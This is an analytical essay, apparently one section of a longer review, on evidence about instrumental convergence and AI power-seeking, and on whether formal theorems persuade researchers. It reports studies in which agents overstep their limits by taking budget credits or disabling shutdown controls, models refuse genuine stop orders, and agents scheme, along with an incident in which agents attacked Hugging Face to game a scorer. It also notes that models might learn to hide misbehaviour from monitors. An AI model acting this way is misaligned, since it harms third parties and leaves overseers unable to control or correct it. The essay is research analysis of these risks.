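A better test of the informal thesis varies how useful a forbidden action is and holds everything else fixed. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) does this with seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a cloud service is about to slow down because its budget has run short. The agent can scale the service down and request more money, or it can take credits from another team without the required approval. Other shortcuts include disabling the controls that would shut down a training run. The prompt doesn't mention the shortcut, so the agent has to find it in the files and tools. Ten models attempted each task three times in each of eight variants, for a total of 1,680 attempts.

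The models took the shortcut in 86 attempts, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Blocking the official procedure raised the number from 4 to 37 out of 210. Calling the task critical made no difference. Where the rules allowed the shortcut, making it useless for the task lowered the rate by 7.6 percentage points, from about 8 per cent to almost zero.

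The last comparison is good evidence that usefulness partly drives the behaviour, because permission stayed the same. The agents' records also support this explanation, since the agent had tried the official route first in 74 of the 83 cases where a review confirmed that it took a shortcut for the task. Role-play seems less likely here than in the blackmail story, because only 11 attempts showed clear signs that the model suspected a test, and ten of those did not involve the shortcut. However, a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

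Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues stress that their results do not by themselves confirm the instrumental convergence thesis, or show that agents with different final goals converge on the same means. They found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. They also repeated the blocked variant with the Gemini models, which took the shortcut in 13 of 18 attempts. When the prompt included a reminder of the policy, or the agent had an approved way to report that it was stuck, they took it in 4 of 18.

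Azarm and colleagues' Linux tests support the same conclusion. Across 2,800 tasks, corrected rates of power-seeking ranged from zero to about 5.6 per cent, depending on the model. The correction assumes that every run the judge labelled harmless was harmless, although people checked only a sample. The judge flagged every run in which the prompt explicitly told a model to acquire privileges and persist, so it can at least detect open power-seeking. Some of the apparent power-seeking by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest-scoring model, was confusion. It was shown the names of later tasks in a queue, made up instructions for them and started work. Threatening the models with termination did not raise the overall rate, which was 1 per cent with the threat alone and 2 per cent without it.

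The same models sometimes refused a genuine order to stop. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of security alerts telling it to abandon its task, even though they carried the correct code. Its stated reason was that someone had stolen the code and was trying to trick it. GPT-5.2 refused about 40 per cent and asked for signed credentials that did not exist. Azarm and colleagues count these refusals separately from power-seeking. The refusals support the practical worry that people may be unable to stop a system, but the models' stated reason was distrust of the message, which neither the theorem nor Bostrom's thesis describes.

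Instructions can also produce the behaviour most of the time. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026), a few words at the end of the prompt changed one model's rate of instrumental answers from 4 per cent to 73 per cent. In *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of stress tests, giving agents an explicit long-term goal produced scheming in 74 to 81 per cent of cases, depending on the model. These results fit the conditional worry that an agent with a long-term goal will pursue what serves it, but they are weak evidence that systems will acquire such goals unprompted.

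Training matters more than any theorem to Turner's objection that reward need not become a system's goal. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 successive versions of OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on the same 76 prompts about evading shutdown, deception and similar behaviour. Instrumental reasoning appeared in 25 per cent of answers before preference training and reinforcement learning. It rose to 46 per cent early in reinforcement learning and fell to 12 per cent by the end.

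This counts against the simple prediction that more reinforcement learning makes a model steadily more instrumental. But the rewards came from automatic checks of things like maths answers, and the prompts test what a model writes rather than what it does. Two judging models agreed on only 55 per cent of answers at the peak and 88 per cent at the end, so the fall below the starting level is more reliable than the height of the peak.

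### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, several hundred OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines their motives. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake and wanted the automated scorer to pass them anyway. The attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The agents joined in even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks. Some risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to gain information for the others. METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, so the account may contain errors.

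The incident is stronger evidence for both worries than a staged test would be, because the target was a real company and nobody had designed the situation to tempt the agents. The passing score was a proxy for skill at the tasks, and breaking into another company's systems was a means of getting it. Omohundro's conditional describes this well, since it requires only a goal and some understanding of what helps achieve it.

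The behaviour METR describes is much weaker evidence for the power-seeking theorem. According to METR, the agents were pursuing a passing score, not lasting power or survival. They all had much the same goal, so their behaviour is little evidence about most possible goals. The theorem also models a single agent with one reward function, which doesn't fit agents that put their own score at risk for the group.

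The incident does not settle the dispute about reward either. An agent that seeks a passing score may look as if it has adopted its reward as its goal, but its behaviour is also consistent with Turner's account if training has reinforced the habit of finding ways to pass. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour.

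### What would count against each claim

The worry about proxies would weaken if true reward kept rising however hard developers optimized a learned proxy for it, or if cheating became rarer as models grew more capable. A drop in cheating would need to come with evidence that monitors still catch it. METR takes the open misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol as a sign that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. But METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide it. That concern is reasonable, and it means good behaviour is reassuring only if someone has tested the monitors, for example by planting concealed cheating and measuring how much of it the monitors catch.

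A single Goodhart theorem is easier to test. The lucky-error account predicts that the best-scoring outputs are mostly ordinary ones with large errors in their scores, and that measuring the same outputs more accurately would reveal this. The omitted-attribute account predicts that adding the missing attribute to the proxy would stop the damage to that attribute. Either account could be false for a particular system while reward hacking continued for another reason.

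If capable agents on long tasks left useful resources and access alone without being told to, that would be evidence against the power-seeking worry. The low rates in the office and Linux tests are some evidence of this kind, and they should lower the estimate of power-seeking for current models on short tasks. They are weaker evidence about longer tasks, because the Linux tests allowed at most 25 turns per task and the office tasks were also short.

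Testing the theorem requires a different experiment, one that varies the goals and the number of options. Researchers could train many agents on permuted rewards, as Turner and Tadepalli's result suggests, and check whether the share that avoids shutdown grows with the number of outcomes available to an agent that stays on. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) proposes a way to estimate how much influence an agent has over what happens next, which could help measure those options. The paper also notes that an agent with high empowerment is not necessarily seeking power.

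The theorem and the prose argument lead to different predictions about Thorstad's Dreamland, the network of harmless states with no way out. An agent with an unfinished task should tend to enter it by the theorem's count, but not by Omohundro's reasoning. None of the experiments on language models described here tested this difference. The results of *Instrumental Choices* suggest that the agent would stay out, because the agents in that study responded to whether an action helped with their task.

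## Whether formal proofs persuade machine learning researchers, and at what cost

Experiments can support the worries without any theorem, so the case for proving theorems must rest partly on how a proof affects its readers. In an interview with AXRP (2021), Turner said he wanted to explain in detail why maximizing expected utility would be a bad idea for a very powerful AI system. He hoped this would show where the argument fails, so that designers could look for safer approaches there. The work had also cleared up some of his own confusion. He saw "some persuasion value" in papers that get into "more normal conferences", though he did not think people already working on AI safety needed persuading.

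### What a theorem can gain

NeurIPS accepted the 2021 paper on the power-seeking theorems as a spotlight, a distinction it gives to a small share of papers, and a year later published the sequel by Turner and Tadepalli (2022). The 2021 abstract is written for readers who haven't taken a side. Turner and colleagues say that some researchers "speculate" that intelligent agents would seek power, that others "point out" that such agents need not have human-like instincts, and that their theory is meant to clarify the discussion. The reviewers evidently thought the work was good enough to publish, but they may not have become more worried about AI risk.

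A theorem also gives critics something exact to criticize. One reader of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* commented that it had been hard to engage the rest of the AI field without anything rigorous to build on or challenge. The reader added that even if the formalism had a critical flaw, being able to spot it would be a big step forward.

The formal model drew more specific objections than prose usually does. Another reader of the post pointed out that the model treats the whole state of the world as a single object without parts, which makes it hard to describe resources or agents competing for them. He suggested thinking of a real-time strategy game instead. Players can build and destroy many things, but only a few resource counts matter over long periods, so players who want long-term control compete for the same few resources. Turner agreed. Another researcher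 asked what was "doing the converging", since nothing in the definition approached a limit, and Turner replaced "instrumentally convergent" with "robustly instrumental".

An exact definition can also help opponents. In a debate on the subject, the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote that the scenarios in which killing all humans is the best strategy are "probably close to a set of measure 0", meaning almost none. Turner pointed out that Zador was implicitly estimating a quantity that Turner's theory defines, the probability that an action is optimal given one's beliefs about the agent's goal. The two could then disagree about how large that probability is.

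Other authors can also cite a theorem when they write for machine learning researchers. Ngo and colleagues complain that most earlier writing on the danger relied on abstract concepts not grounded in modern machine learning. To show that many goals give a system a reason to seek power, they start with Bostrom's thesis and Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". They then cite the 2021 theorem as "a formal statement of the instrumental convergence thesis", along with its extensions to some suboptimal policies and to agents with learned goals. Finally, they cite experiments, including one in which language models trained to maximize their score in text-based games took the most power-seeking actions. Their claim would have some support without the theorem, but a reader who distrusts informal arguments may rely mostly on the proof.

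The phrase "a formal statement" also overstates what the 2021 paper covers. In an online discussion, one critic said that the paper addresses only self-preservation, whereas Bostrom's thesis covers several instrumental goals. The critic added that an early version claimed a theorem about acquiring resources, which later versions reduced to a conjecture. A defender replied that the paper presents power-seeking as one specific instance of the thesis. The defender is correct, but Ngo and colleagues' citation omits that qualification.

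### What researchers say about the arguments

There is little evidence on whether formal results about AI risk change minds. When AXRP asked Turner whether anyone had changed their mind because of the paper, he thought there might have been "a handful" of significant shifts, though none from one extreme to the other. The question was about people in AI safety, many of whom already believed the conclusion. When he reported that agents do not tend to seek power under certain narrow conditions, some of them became suspicious of his model because the result contradicted what they believed. Someone who doubts a model only when they disagree with its results will learn little from formal proofs.

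Surveys and interviews reach people outside AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) drew its survey statements from interviews that Vael Gates held with AI experts in early 2022. Gates interviewed 97 people, nearly all selected from submissions to two leading machine learning conferences. In one question, Gates presented the argument that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off, and that this is dangerous.

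The interviewees were split on this argument. The most common objections from those who rejected it were that developers would not choose a training objective that created such incentives, or that people or other AI systems would provide oversight. Five to six months later, 51 per cent of those who answered a follow-up said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work.

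These figures suggest that a long conversation can influence researchers. But there was no comparison group, the participants judged the effect themselves, and they heard the argument in prose, not as a proof. The power-seeking theorem also does not answer the two most common objections. A proof about most reward functions does not refute someone who expects developers to choose an unusual one. It does answer someone who thinks only human instincts could make a machine seek power, but that was not one of the two. Some interviewees who did not want to work on the problem said they would need to see examples of it in current systems, which require experiments.

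Gates and a colleague also ran a pilot survey in which 28 authors of machine learning papers rated introductory materials on AI safety. They scored each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. They tended to prefer technical pieces by machine learning researchers to philosophical ones. A series of blog posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt scored highest overall, and a piece by Carlsmith scored lowest. In their comments, participants often objected to philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on existential risk, and asked for empirical evidence.

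The survey shows which pieces a few researchers liked, but it did not measure how far each piece had changed their minds. Steinhardt discusses the risk only in part of the last of his four posts, so there was less to disagree with. The pieces also differed in content, length and the fame of their authors, and one was a talk by Gates. The participants probably knew who was running the survey.

Writing can be "technical" here without being formal. Steinhardt's posts are technical because he discusses machine learning systems in the terms their builders use, but they are prose. A theorem about optimal policies in a finite Markov decision process is formal, but a researcher may learn nothing from it about how training works, and one who wants empirical evidence may find it as speculative as philosophy. The survey therefore supports writing about actual systems more than it supports proving theorems.

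Field emailed 1,090 people to measure their familiarity with the ideas and received 111 responses, about two thirds of them from academics. Of the respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. Field writes in the abstract that only 21 per cent had heard of the term, but in the body of the paper he gives that figure as the share who knew it well or fairly well. The low response rate makes it risky to generalize to the whole field.

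Participants rated statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives some of the average ratings from before they read anything.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 0.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 1.64 |
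| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 1.70 |
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 1.32 |

There were only about ten safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship, so the exact differences between the groups mean little. Still, of these four statements, the groups were closest on the one about self-preservation, which is also the closest to the subject of the power-seeking theorem. About half of all participants agreed with it, although most of them barely knew the term "instrumental convergence". A theorem may also bear on the off switch, since it offers a reason why a system would resist being turned off, but it cannot show that the resistance would succeed.

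Field found that the least concerned participants were also the least familiar with safety concepts, and he concludes that communication should begin with those concepts. The correlation does not show that teaching the concepts would make unconcerned people worry, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

The survey also included a randomized test in which each participant rated the statements before and after reading one of four passages. Three passages contained warnings about technology, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that did not discuss existential risk. This design can separate the effect of an argument from the effect of taking part, which the interviews could not do. But none of the passages was a theorem. No published study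 seems to have given researchers the same argument with and without a proof, so nobody knows how much the proof adds.

### What the theorems cost

The drawbacks are better documented, though mostly by people with strong views on the theorems. Turner later regretted spending thousands of hours on this work, and readers spend time on it too. The critic in the online discussion reported spending probably more than 40 hours on the 2021 paper and counted about 19 non-trivial definitions. The critic thought very few people understood the main theorems or knew which environments they covered, even though people in AI safety had praised the work highly. The critic advised against using the paper for outreach, even if a leading conference accepted it, and against citing it as a formal proof of a core argument.

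Turner rejected most of this. He said the theory already explained the examples he had built it to explain, and that he could nearly always apply it to new environments he thought of. But he conceded that the paper did not state the general principle behind one of its main results and that this needed fixing. He had also written that optimal policies for a robot in a room with a vase tend to avoid breaking the vase. When the critic objected, he corrected this, explaining that he meant they tend not to break it immediately. If the author can leave out such an important qualification, a reader with one afternoon for the paper can easily miss it too.

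People who recommend the work can leave out more of the detail. One speaker told an audience that a system optimizing any of "a large class" of objectives has a strong reason to reach states with many more options, but did not mention that the environment must have certain symmetries. Another participant in these discussions noted that people in other fields that borrow advanced mathematics, such as theoretical economics, often complain that authors overstate the mathematics or use it to intimidate readers.

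A theorem can also mislead readers who understand its limits. Turner thought the sequel to the 2021 paper communicated concerns about power-seeking to machine learning researchers better than the original, because it might apply to realistic agents. Yet whenever he imagined posting it, he felt that sharing the result would "just make it worse", because he had come to think that the usual worries about utility maximization were subtly misguided. In his 2023 note on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, he says he expects the post to harm readers' research intuitions unless they have already absorbed his later essay on reward. Refuting the theorem may not undo that harm, since a reader can learn that trained systems are not optimal and still believe that they want reward.

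This makes it hard to count persuasion itself as a benefit. In a discussion of the pilot survey, one participant was extremely worried about choosing arguments because they convince people rather than because they are true. If a proof persuades researchers mainly because it looks rigorous, it will persuade them just as well when the bridging claim is false.

### Whether caveats help

The 2021 paper stated its main limits, but the critic said that its title could still suggest that it proves a core argument for existential risk. Turner replied that he had hedged the paper's claims more carefully than most work he could recall, and that at some point "you're hedging too much". The title does include the most important qualification, the word "optimal", but readers unfamiliar with the theory may take an optimal policy to mean any very good one.

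Ngo and colleagues repeat the qualifications that the result concerns optimal policies, random reward functions and a wide class of environments. They omit the warning that learned policies are rarely optimal, though they cite the extension to some suboptimal ones. A revised version of their paper, which cites work from 2024, still describes the theorem as a formal statement of the thesis, although Turner had by then called his own post about the theorem practically irrelevant to alignment. Their description of the mathematics is fair, but it doesn't tell readers what Turner now thinks of the theorem's relevance.

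A caveat can also lose its effect because of what follows it. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* ends with a list of limitations, including that its results do not prove that power-seeking is hard to discourage. Turner then asks readers to imagine having good formal reasons to suspect that typing random strings will usually blow up their computer and kill them. They would find out what makes the computer blow up before typing anything, even if they planned to type their thesis rather than random strings.

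This analogy is an informal bridging claim, because it treats a result about random goals as a reason to fear goals that developers choose. It is persuasive to someone who knows nothing else about computers, but a person who has typed safely for years has better evidence than the theorem, at least about ordinary typing. Developers likewise have experience with trained systems, although that experience may be weak evidence about far more capable ones.

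Nobody seems to have tested whether caveats change what readers of these papers believe. Caveats probably help careful readers. But a reader who is told that learned policies are rarely optimal still cannot tell whether the result is slightly weaker for trained systems or worthless for them, and listing more limits would not fix that.

### What an author can state in advance

An author could instead say which premise the theorem supports. The 2021 theorem supports the premise that many goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. Ngo and colleagues also need to argue that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking, and that misaligned systems could gain control of key levers of power. The theorem supports neither of those claims.

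The author could then state the bridging claim in a testable form. Here, the claim would be roughly that training spreads goals much as permuting a reward function does, and that the resulting systems pursue their goals well enough for optimal behaviour to be a useful guide. Turner came close to this in his post when he wrote that, if a single state represents deactivation, no reasonable model could have most agents agreeing to be deactivated. That is clear enough to attack, and Thorstad does so with Dreamland, which replaces the single state with several.

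Finally, the author could say what they would withdraw if part of the bridging claim failed. For the 2021 theorem, the answers might look like this:

| Claim that fails | What the author should withdraw | What the failure leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Trained systems are close to optimal | The 2021 theorem as direct support | The result about retargetability, and Omohundro's chess robot |
| Counting goals is a fair guide to training | All the theorems that count goals, and prose arguments from "most possible goals" | Arguments about a system with a known goal |
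| Trained systems pursue goals in the relevant sense | Those arguments too, as applied to these systems | The danger from misuse, and from people who deliberately build systems with goals |

An author could also help by stating how much the proof changed their own estimate of the risk. Turner did something like this when he told AXRP that the paper alone should not be a significant update about real-world risk. That statement would have reached more of the right readers if it had been in the paper's abstract. Putting it on record would also prevent a critic who later showed that trained systems are not optimal from claiming to have refuted everything in the table, and prevent a defender from saying that the theorem had never mattered.

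A few sentences would take little room even in a nine-page conference paper. But they might make the paper less impressive to reviewers, and an author who wants the proof to persuade people has a reason to leave them out.

### Measuring gain and cost together

An experiment could measure that trade-off. Researchers who do not know the theorem would first estimate the probability that a highly capable trained system would resist shutdown. Each would then read one of three randomly assigned texts: a prose argument, that argument with the theorem, or both with a statement of what the theorem's failure would imply. The texts would omit their authors' names so that fame could not affect the result. Participants would then estimate the probability again and answer a few questions about what the theorem covers.

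Two weeks later, the groups that had seen the theorem would read a correct explanation of why its assumptions fail for trained systems. The prose group would read an unrelated article of the same length. Everyone would then give a final estimate. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| What the group read | First estimate | After the argument | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
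| Prose | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| Prose and theorem | 20% | 35% | 18% |
| Prose, theorem and advance statement | 20% | 31% | 24% |

In this example, the theorem adds 10 percentage points at first, but readers who later hear the refutation end 7 points below those who never saw the theorem. With the advance statement, the theorem adds 6 points at first, and readers who hear the refutation end 1 point below. If a proportion p of readers eventually hears the refutation, the average change compared with prose alone is 10(1 − p) − 7p = 10 − 17p points without the statement, and 6(1 − p) − p = 6 − 7p points with it. The statement is therefore the better choice if more than 40 per cent of readers hear the refutation, even for someone who only wants researchers to worry more. For someone who wants them to judge the evidence correctly, 35 per cent before the refutation may be as much of a mistake as 18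 per cent after it.

Estimates slightly below the prose group's would not always reflect an error, since a failed attempt at proof can be weak evidence against the worry. To find out whether participants were making the disputed inference, the experimenters would have to ask them directly whether the failed assumption shows that trained systems will accept shutdown. They should also look for people whose estimates rose because of the theorem and did not fall when they learned that it does not apply.

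The experiment would need many more participants than the existing surveys had. If estimates within each group typically varied by about 25 points around the average, the experiment would need about 400 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference. At Field's response rate of one in ten, that would require about 12,000 invitations. With groups of 28, roughly the size of those in his reading test, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 19 points or more.
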